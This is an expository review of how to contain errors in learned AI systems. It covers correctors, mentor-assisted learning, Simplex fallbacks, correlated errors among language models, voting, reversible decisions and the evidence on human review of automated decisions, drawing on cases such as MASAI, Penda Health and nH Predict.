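*Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees* (Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues, 2024) describes how to train a small second program, called a corrector, to accept or reject a model's answers without retraining the model. The corrector combines the model's internal features for each case into a single score, designed so that past errors tend to score low and past successes high. The developer then sets a threshold below which, say, 90% of the known errors fall. The corrector rejects any answer that scores below the threshold, and a person or another model can take the case.

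The method gives a lower bound on the probability that the corrector will reject a new error. The bound depends on how many past errors the developer has. One test used photographs of broken Roman pottery, which a neural network had to sort into five forms. The bound implied that at most 9% of new errors would get past the corrector for the form with 1,562 known errors, and at most 46% for the form with 45.

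The original network was right on about 42% of the 887 test photographs. With the corrector, the system decided only 157 of them and got 108, or 69%, right. The corrector withheld about 90% of the network's errors but also about 70% of its correct answers. The results varied widely between forms, with 4% of errors getting through for one and 73% for another.

For two of the five forms, more errors got through than the bound allows (58% against 39%, and 73% against 46%). Tyukin and colleagues think this is probably because the test contained only 12 and 15 errors for these forms. Another possible reason is that the proof assumes the developer chooses how to compute the single number without using the data that set the threshold. The researchers acknowledge that they had too few photographs to use separate data for each step. The proof also assumes that new cases come from the same source as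 the old ones, so a corrector's guarantee does not cover kinds of error that the model has never made before.

### Asking before an irreversible mistake

All these methods need a record of past cases, and a corrector's record must include some mistakes. That is acceptable for pottery, but not when mistakes cannot be undone. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, note that nearly all of learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any error. In their example, one of two actions leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. A learner can find out which is which only by trying one, and if it picks the wrong one, it cannot recover.

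Their solution is to let the learner ask a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises a surgical robot. At each step the learner picks a default action, then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that action. If the two situations are similar enough, it goes ahead. Otherwise it asks the mentor, follows the answer and remembers it. Because this test is based on familiarity, the learner will ask about a strange case even if its default action has a high probability. It also asks at random from time to time to improve its default choices.

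Plaut and colleagues prove that, over a long enough period, the learner does almost as well as the mentor while the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero. The added risk of catastrophe, compared with letting the mentor act throughout, also falls towards zero. But if the mentor makes fatal mistakes, the learner may copy them.

The rate of questions falls slowly if it takes many measurements to describe a situation. With n measurements, the bound on questions over T steps grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one measurement and about 530,000 with ten. A patient's record contains many more than ten, so the theorem guarantees little independence within any realistic period. This is partly because the learner starts with no knowledge, and Plaut and colleagues expect existing data to help considerably.

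The proof also assumes that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one, and that the learner can measure similarity perfectly. This is reasonable for two spots on an X-ray that measure 3 mm and 3.1 mm and are otherwise alike. It fails for the altered panda, which was almost identical to a picture the classifier could label correctly. Plaut and colleagues describe the algorithm as "not ready for practical usage", partly because reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an open problem.

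The mentor also has to answer before the learner acts. A doctor can usually answer in time for a prescription or a diagnosis, but a person can't answer in time when a car meets an unfamiliar obstacle at highway speed.

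## Fallbacks, backup systems and reversible decisions

A simple program can take over from a learned one much faster than a person can answer a question. If a car's learned software steers towards an obstacle, a program that only brakes can intervene within a fraction of a second. Engineers also add backup systems and arrange decisions so that somebody can undo a mistake before it does much harm. None of these methods requires the learned part to be error-free, so they bear directly on premise 4.

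### A simple controller in reserve

In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs a machine, and a simpler one can take over. *GURU* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 paper by Sha and cites later uses in aircraft and spacecraft. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts. The high-performance controller does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. The safe controller is much simpler and typically just brings the machine to a halt. A monitor switches between the two, using a rule that engineers have to design for each use.

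Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). Its brakes take half a second to respond and then slow it by 5 metres per second every second. The car covers 10 metres before the brakes respond and 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 metres while braking, so it needs 50 metres to stop. The monitor measures, ten times a second, the distance to the nearest stationary object ahead. The car moves 2 metres between checks, so the monitor hands control to the braking program at 52 metres.

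If the learned software mistakes a parked lorry for open sky, the car still stops in time, because the calculation does not depend on why the car is heading for it. Unlike the learned software, the braking program does not need to be able to drive the car to its destination. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to Simplex: the safe controller only has to maintain or restore safety, so engineers can keep it simple enough to verify. Once the car is safe and stable, the monitor can return control to the learned software, according to *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025).

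The guarantee holds only if the car can stop within 50 metres. If rain halves the braking force, the car needs 90 metres, and a monitor that waits until the lorry is 52 metres away will let the car hit it at about 50 km/h. Engineers could assume the road is always wet, but the car would then brake needlessly on dry roads. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off. The more precisely engineers can establish when the safe controller can still recover, the more freedom they can give the complex one. The paper's design works this out for the current conditions and stayed safe in tests with deliberately introduced faults.

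The monitor also has to detect the lorry. If it finds obstacles with the same learned software as the controller, one mistake makes both fail, so a separate radar would help. No monitor can prevent this car from hitting a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead.

### When there is nothing safe to fall back to

Simplex works only if engineers can write down the limit and check it while the system is running, as they can with a minimum distance to an obstacle or a maximum safe dose of a drug. They can't check whether a diagnosis is correct in this way, because checking a diagnosis usually takes about as much medical judgement as making it.

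The other condition is that the system has a safe state, one it can fall back to without serious harm. Knight and Leveson describe two examples in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, two separately written programs controlled the signals, and if they disagreed, the signals turned red. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, the movable surfaces that help a wing fly slowly. If their outputs differed by too much, the system disconnected. Unlike a train, an aircraft cannot stop where it is, but the A310's crew could fly and land safely without this system.

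Emergency triage has no safe state to fall back to. Suppose five badly injured people arrive at a hospital with two free operating theatres, and a learned system ranks them by urgency. If a monitor detects a fault in the ranking, the hospital cannot keep the patients safe by suspending surgery. It could treat them in order of arrival, which is easy to verify, but the most urgent patient might then come last. A nurse could rank them instead, if one is free, but would also make mistakes. Someone may die under every option, including waiting, so the hospital has to choose the procedure that does the least harm.

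### What a second system adds

Designers can add a backup if a machine has no safe state or if they want it to keep working after a fault. Two systems that each fail 1% of the time fail together in 0.01 × 0.01 of cases, or once in 10,000, provided their failures are independent. But suppose 10% of each system's failures are common-cause failures, in which one event, such as a power cut, disables both. These occur in 0.1% of cases, and the remaining failures coincide in 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.0081%. In total, both systems fail in 0.1081% of cases, or about once in 925.

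| Systems | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 10% of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |

If the same cause can make all the systems fail, a third system adds almost no protection, and adding more would help little. The designers would do better to remove the shared cause, for example by giving each system its own power supply.

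Butler and Finelli show how much a safety claim can depend on the assumption that errors are independent. They imagine three programs that control a life-critical system by majority vote, each of which is wrong once in a million runs. If their errors are independent, at least two programs will be wrong at once in about three runs per trillion. At one run a second, the system has about a one in 93 million chance of failing in any hour. If the programs always fail on the same inputs, the chance is about one in 280.

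They think it is reasonable to assume that hardware in separate boxes with separate power supplies fails independently, but not that programs do, because program faults come from human reasoning. Testing cannot settle whether two programs fail independently. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. They might actually do so once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often, yet a century of testing would probably not reveal a single joint failure.

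### Separately written programs

In 1986 Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for an anti-missile program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students agreed not to discuss their work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it counted as finished. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests.

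Six of the programs never failed, and all but four were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, while independent failures would have produced only about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the 1,255 tests, eight programs failed at once. One shared fault occurred because more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0.

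Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and they did not conclude that combining programs is useless. Their subjects were students, most with little professional experience, but the most experienced real-time programmer among them wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in other subjects' programs.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Twenty-three language models wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more of those 48 then failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. By Shape of Code's count, at least two programs in each language failed together on about 425 tests, so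 changing the programming language made little difference.

Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs, from an average of 387 per million tests for a single program to 131 for a group. About two-thirds of the groups never failed. If failures had been independent, however, the average group would have failed less than once per million tests. An agency that buys three programs may therefore get a useful improvement, but it should measure that improvement by testing those programs together instead of calculating it from their separate error rates.

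A vote also does not protect against a bad specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) makes this point about groups of AI models that judge a program against a specification they did not write and cannot question. Three separately written versions of Robodebt's averaging rule would have produced the same unlawful debts.

### Language models that share mistakes

Companies that want to check a language model's answer often use another language model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random guesses among the three wrong options would have agreed a third of the time. In a comparison of 349 models on another set of questions, most with ten options, pairs of models agreed on 42% of their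 joint errors, compared with about 13% for random guesses. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

Some of this agreement may come from the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will all give the right answer and be marked wrong. Both people and models are also more likely to choose some wrong options than others. Neither explanation gives an agency reason to expect that a second model will catch the first one's errors on cases with a tempting wrong answer.

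Measurements from 2026 suggest that newer models also tend to make the same errors as each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%, so the majority vote overruled its right answers more often than it corrected its wrong ones. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of models from three developers over 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

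In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 language models in the study failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. No method of voting among these models or picking one model's answer could have scored above 94.8%. A standard statistical model based on how often pairs of models failed together predicted that all of them would fail on only about 2% of problems. With only 17 shared failures, the true rate could be between 3% and 8%. The paper is a preprint by a single author at a company.

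Comparing models in pairs can mislead on problems other than those 17, as an example with three models and four questions shows. In the first case, all three models are wrong on question 1, and each is also wrong alone on one other question. In the second case, a different pair is wrong on each of questions 1, 2 and 3, and all three models are right on question 4. Every model is wrong on two questions in both cases, and every pair is wrong together on one, so the pairwise results are identical. But all three models are wrong together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and on none in the second.

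A backup is more useful if it works differently from the main system, as the hard-wired backup at Sizewell B does. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or sensors because copies of a learned component can share its design faults. The benefits agency could compare a claim with employers' wage records instead of running another model on the same form.

A backup that shares some of the main system's errors can still be worth having if the agency uses it to detect mistakes. Suppose two systems each misjudge 1% of claims, 10% of those errors have a shared cause, and each system can only approve or refuse. If the agency acts only when they agree, it will act wrongly on about 0.11% of claims instead of 1%. The systems will disagree on about 1.8% of claims, which caseworkers can decide.

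### A million steps without an error

Voting among runs of a single language model can also work very well on a suitable task. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models working alone usually failed with more than five or six disks.

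MAKER makes a separate request to the model for every move. Each request contains the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model has to return the next move and the new position. The software repeats the request until the model has returned one answer three more times than any other.

A simple calculation shows why a lead of three is so effective. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. Swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence that puts the right answer k votes ahead produces a sequence that puts the wrong answer k ahead. The original sequence is (p ÷ (1 − p))^k times as likely, so those are the odds that the right answer wins. If the model errs once in 1,000 moves, a lead of three makes the odds 999^3 to 1, or about a billion to one. Over a million moves, the model would make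 about 1,000 errors without voting, but with voting it has about a 99.9% chance of making none.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model, and completed the puzzle without a single wrong move. This is direct evidence against the idea that a component's error rate must ruin a long task. But the puzzle had several features that made success possible:

- The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out.
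- Each step was tiny, and the request contained everything the model needed.
- The right answer was more likely than any wrong one at every step.
- The model's errors were mostly random slips. In two runs on the same 10,000 steps, it got no step wrong both times.

The errors were not entirely random, because a few steps had much higher error rates for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The researchers reduced this problem by discarding answers that were very long or in the wrong format, which often came from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong. They accept that ordinary code can solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test how reliably models carry out instructions. They also leave open how many important tasks can be divided into such small steps.

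A benefits agency could use the voting method to copy dates from a form or add up wages. Using it to decide whether two people live together as a couple would be much riskier, because the model may misunderstand the legal test in the same way every time. If each vote has only a 40% chance of being right, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the right answer's chance of winning to 23%, and a larger lead reduces it further.

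### Decisions that somebody can undo

An agency can also reduce harm by changing what happens after an error. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state, among the controls for AI agents. An agency can give administrative decisions similar protection by delaying when they take effect, making them provisional for a time, or limiting each one to a small amount of money or a few people.

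For the hypothetical benefits agency, the nearest equivalent to a red signal is to keep paying flagged claimants until they have had a hearing. Each week of waiting means the agency pays 9,500 fraudulent claims for another week, while 19,800 honest claimants keep money that an immediate stop would have taken from them. The delay is justified if losing a week's money is at least 48% as bad for an honest claimant as paying a fraudulent claim for a week is for the agency. It is surely far worse than that for people who depend on the money for food and rent.

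Hearings cost money too. At two hours each, 29,300 hearings would take 58,600 hours, the work of about 39 full-time caseworkers. If the agency hires too few caseworkers, the queue will grow and the fraudulent payments will add up. The agency could shorten the queue by quickly checking each file first and closing cases that are obviously mistakes, since it needs to hear from a claimant only if it still intends to stop her payments.

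The rule for claimants who don't reply matters as much as the length of the delay. Robodebt gave people a chance to produce payslips, but the debt stood if they did not. Someone who has moved house or is in hospital may never open the letter. If payment stops automatically after 28 days, the delay only postpones their loss. To protect them, the agency has to keep paying until a member of staff has tried to reach them and judged the case.

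This arrangement doesn't help someone applying for the first time, because she has no payment to continue. The agency could pay her provisionally while it investigates, but if it later demands the money back, an honest mistake could leave her with a debt she can't pay. To avoid this, it could demand repayment only from people who knowingly gave false information. Similarly, a prescribing system could renew a week's tablets instead of three months' worth while a doctor checks a doubtful case. The patient would not run out, and a wrong renewal would last only a week.

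Limiting how many times a system can act in a day protects against a sudden surge of errors. The agency decides about 4,000 claims per working day and normally flags about 117. Suppose a faulty update makes the system flag 20% of claims, or 800 a day. If nobody notices for a month, it will flag about 16,800 claims. If the software instead halts at 200 flags in a day and alerts an engineer, the faulty flagging stops on the first day. The limit would not help the roughly 79 honest claimants whom the system wrongly flags on a normal day, so the agency would still need the hearings.

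Some harm lasts even after an agency reverses its decision. If a family loses its home after six weeks without benefits, repaying the benefits does not return the home. An amputation or a missile strike cannot be undone. A surgeon can often wait a day for a second opinion, but an air-defence crew may have only seconds to decide. Where there is time to wait, the delay protects people only if the reviewer is able and willing to overrule the system.

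## Human review of automated decisions

The most commonly proposed remedy for automated errors is to have a person review the system's decisions. Reviewers can correct wrong decisions, but they also miss some errors and overturn some correct decisions. If a system is rarely wrong, even a careful reviewer may add more errors than she removes.

### Four kinds of supervision

"Human oversight" can refer to at least four arrangements:

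- A person makes the decision and the system advises her, as when a doctor asks a language model for possible diagnoses.
- The system proposes a decision, and a person has to approve it before it takes effect. Nolla's acne pilot in Utah does this for its first 100 patients.
- The system acts on its own while a person watches and may intervene, like a driver supervising a car that steers itself.
- The system's decision takes effect, and a person examines it only if somebody appeals.

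If a caseworker has to approve each decision but accepts whatever the system recommends, the system is effectively making the decisions. A person who only monitors the system has a harder job, because it goes ahead unless she notices the problem and intervenes in time.

Appeals help only the people who file them. Suppose the benefits agency stops payment on all 19,800 honest claims that its system flags. If 10% of those claimants appeal and the appeals officer decides 80% of their cases correctly, 1,584 people get their money back and 18,216 do not.

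### When a reviewer adds more errors than she removes

Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of its errors that a reviewer catches, and w the share of its correct decisions that she wrongly overturns. After review, the error rate is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w.

The errors that remain after human review are those the reviewer misses plus those she adds. The benefits agency's system errs in 2.03% of cases. If a reviewer catches half of its errors and wrongly overturns 1% of its correct decisions, the error rate falls to 1.99%.

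If human reviewers checked one million claims, they would correct 10,150 errors and introduce 9,797 new ones, a net reduction of 353 errors. At half an hour per claim, the review would take 500,000 hours, or about 1,400 hours for each net error removed.

Review lowers the error rate when the errors it removes outnumber those it adds:

e × c > (1 − e) × w,

which rearranges to

e > w ÷ (c + w).

This reviewer improves the results only if the system's error rate is above 0.01 ÷ 0.51, or 1.96%, and the agency's system is just above that threshold. If the supplier halved the system's error rate and she worked exactly as before, she would make the results worse.

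| System's error rate | Error rate after this review | Highest share of correct decisions she could overturn without doing net harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9% | 5.6% |
| 2.03% | 1.99% | 1.04% |
| 1% | 1.49% | 0.51% |
| 0.1% | 1.05% | 0.05% |
| 0.01% | 1.00% | 0.005% |

When a system rarely errs, nearly every decision a human reviewer sees is correct, so she has far more chances to overturn a correct decision than to fix a wrong one. If the system errs once in 1,000 cases and she catches half of those errors, her review reduces the total number of errors only if she wrongly overturns at most one in 2,000 correct decisions.

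The agency would do much better to review only the 29,300 flagged claims, 68% of which are honest. With the same skill, caseworkers would clear 9,900 honest claimants and wrongly clear 95 fraudulent ones. The overall error rate would fall to about 1.05%, and the review would take 14,650 hours. Nearly all the errors that reviewers add in the full review come from stopping honest claims that the system had let through, which they could not do if they were only allowed to lift stops.

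The formula counts all errors equally. A hospital might accept more errors overall if its reviewers caught the fatal ones and added only minor ones, but it would need to know how often they do each.

### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the ratings. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

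| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If we treat the very experienced radiologists as reviewers of the AI, they caught 45.5% of its errors but departed from 17.7% of its correct suggestions. By the formula, they would improve only a system that was wrong in more than 28% of cases. The inexperienced group would improve a system only if it was wrong more than about half the time.

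Those thresholds are probably too high for real screening, because the scale has several categories and an answer that is one category off may not change what happens to the patient. The AI was also simulated and erred far more often than systems in clinical use, and the answers had no real consequences. Still, the drop at every level of experience is large enough to take seriously.

An AI system can also mislead human reviewers by failing to flag a problem. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, and ten readers are too few to give a reliable figure for ordinary practice.

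Experience may protect people from an AI's errors better in some tasks than in others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as normal without the AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times.

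Training has not reliably solved the problem. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

People also defer to advice from other people. In one experiment, physicians did about equally badly with the same wrong advice whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Reviewing decisions would therefore still be difficult if a junior caseworker replaced the system.

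Real consultations may produce less copying than these experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, found that a classifier could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show how often a doctor would catch a particular wrong assessment.

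### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

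People and AI systems working together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (g = −0.27) when people chose between fixed options, a task that resembles most official decisions.

When people outperformed the AI, combining the two produced better results than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

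One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for the two together. It was also right 73% of the time when classifying birds, but people alone scored 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine.

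In experiments, human involvement reduced accuracy on average when the system was already more accurate than people, which is when automation looks most attractive. This weakens the case for requiring a human to approve such a system's output. However, the experiments mostly tested people who decide with advice, and they measured average performance. They provide little evidence about an appeals officer who has new documents, or a reviewer whose only task is to stop a few disastrous errors.

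The pattern is the same with newer AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, examined 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the underlying numbers may be wrong.

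Combinations of people and AI did better when the two handled different parts of a task. This is only an association, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned separate parts in advance.

### Doctors with language models

Sánchez reviews a trial of open-ended diagnosis in which Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The written cases supplied facts that a doctor would have to get from a real patient, so GPT-4's lead might shrink in a clinic. A later trial found a modest improvement when GPT-4 helped physicians with patient care tasks, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence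 Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*.

Clinics run by Penda Health in Nairobi tried the reverse, with the AI checking the human. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. A language model reads the patient's record as the clinician fills it in and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the clinician until she acknowledges it, but she still makes the decision.

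*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. There was no significant difference between the two groups in whether patients reported feeling better. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, co-wrote the study.

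*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a later randomised trial of the tool, enrolled 9,691 patients under 103 clinical officers. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. When they had the AI, clinical officers wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans.

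The trial also shows that people can ignore a lot of good advice. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed only 195 of the 1,000, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if those 716 included all 195 fully followed alerts and all 82 that the panel rated lower, clinicians wrongly disregarded some or all of the advice in at least 439 sound alerts.

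Unlike the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, who trusted the machine too much, these clinicians apparently trusted it too little. Penda had already learned that clinicians may start to ignore alerts if the software raises too many. A hospital therefore can't fix both problems by telling staff to trust the software more or less, because staff need to be able to tell which alerts are right.

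### One radiologist or two

Breast screening in Sweden is the best example of a successful division of labour. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to one in which an AI system first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also used the AI to help detect cancers.

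Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.0 without it, while the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. But the single readers could still have been missing dangerous cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which reports the final results, therefore counts interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screen and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen.

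| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers that screening detected (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers decided in advance to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers. The confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more interval cancers, so the procedure narrowly passed. The trial did not show that the AI reduces interval cancers. It also did not measure deaths, or how many of the extra cancers would never have harmed anyone. It covered one AI system in one national programme.

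The AI in MASAI mainly determined which screening exams a second radiologist would read, and it never cleared a woman on its own. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that, in Norwegian data, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. Under MASAI's rules, one radiologist would still have read the exams for the other 12.9%, but no radiologist would have read them if a low score had been enough to clear a woman.

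### The nH Predict case

Reviewers can correct errors only if their employer lets them act on what they find. The algorithm nH Predict estimates how much care patients will need after leaving hospital, including how long they should stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. It belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are government-funded health insurance that private companies provide to older Americans.

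According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that internal documents showed managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the length the algorithm projected. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Staff had almost no room to disagree with the algorithm if the goal applied to each patient, but if it applied to an average, they could have extended some stays by shortening others.

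UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm decides claims. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that staff use the algorithm as a guide to what care a patient may need, and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

Families of two deceased patients sued in November 2023, alleging that UnitedHealth used the algorithm to wrongly deny care. In February 2025 a federal court in Minnesota dismissed several of their claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith (Becker's, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). At that stage, a court decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a claim. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records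 on whether the technology was designed to override doctors' judgement (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*).

In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence on a class action to 14 September 2026. UnitedHealth then asked to add a new defence. The plaintiffs objected on 17 August in *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, which treats the motions to certify a class as still to come. By then, the court had not decided whether the case could proceed for all the affected patients or whether the allegations were true.

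The reported target would make review ineffective even if every reviewer were excellent. Reviewers who are not allowed to depart from the algorithm cannot correct its errors or add their own, so the error rate does not change, even though the company pays for their time and patients see a human name on the decision.

### The charge that oversight rules protect bad systems

In 2022, after surveying 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green argued that people are unable to perform the required oversight. He also argued that the policies do harm by making faulty or controversial algorithms look legitimate. An agency can adopt such an algorithm by promising that a person will supervise it. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the supervisor.

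One proposal would shift the main responsibility for oversight from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that using it is appropriate and that evidence supports the proposed form of human oversight.

One of the cases Sánchez reviews supports this. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Even conscientious doctors could not measure these error rates by seeing one alert at a time, because doing so required collecting results across patients.

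Green's first claim is too strong if it means that people can never supervise algorithms usefully, because the radiologists in MASAI did so. In the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024, when people alone outperformed the AI, people and AI together also did better on average than either alone. Green's second claim holds against any rule that only requires a human to be present. The best reply to him is that review can work under conditions an agency can check: the reviewer has enough time, information of her own and the authority to disagree, and the agency measures her performance.

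### Checking the reviewers

It is easiest to check whether reviewers have enough time. The benefits agency would need about ten full-time caseworkers to spend half an hour reading each of its 29,300 flagged claims. If it employs two, they have six minutes per claim. The agency could detect such a shortage from logs of how long caseworkers keep files open, although a file can be open without anybody reading it.

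A caseworker who sees only the system's inputs faces the same gaps in the evidence as the system does. She can do better with independent information, such as a telephone call to the claimant or wage records. To find out whether caseworkers use such information, the agency can have some of them record a judgement before they see the system's output and compare their accuracy with that of caseworkers who see the output first. If the second group agrees with the system much more often, especially when it is wrong, the output is swaying that group's judgements. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, so the agency should also make the underlying documents easy to open.

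A reviewer's authority to overrule a system is harder to see from outside. An opinion piece in FedScoop, a news site about US government technology, warns that a reviewer may meet the formal requirement but lack the institutional support to challenge a system. An auditor could look for targets like the one STAT reported, and check whether managers reverse caseworkers' overrides and whether staff who often disagree with the system get worse appraisals.

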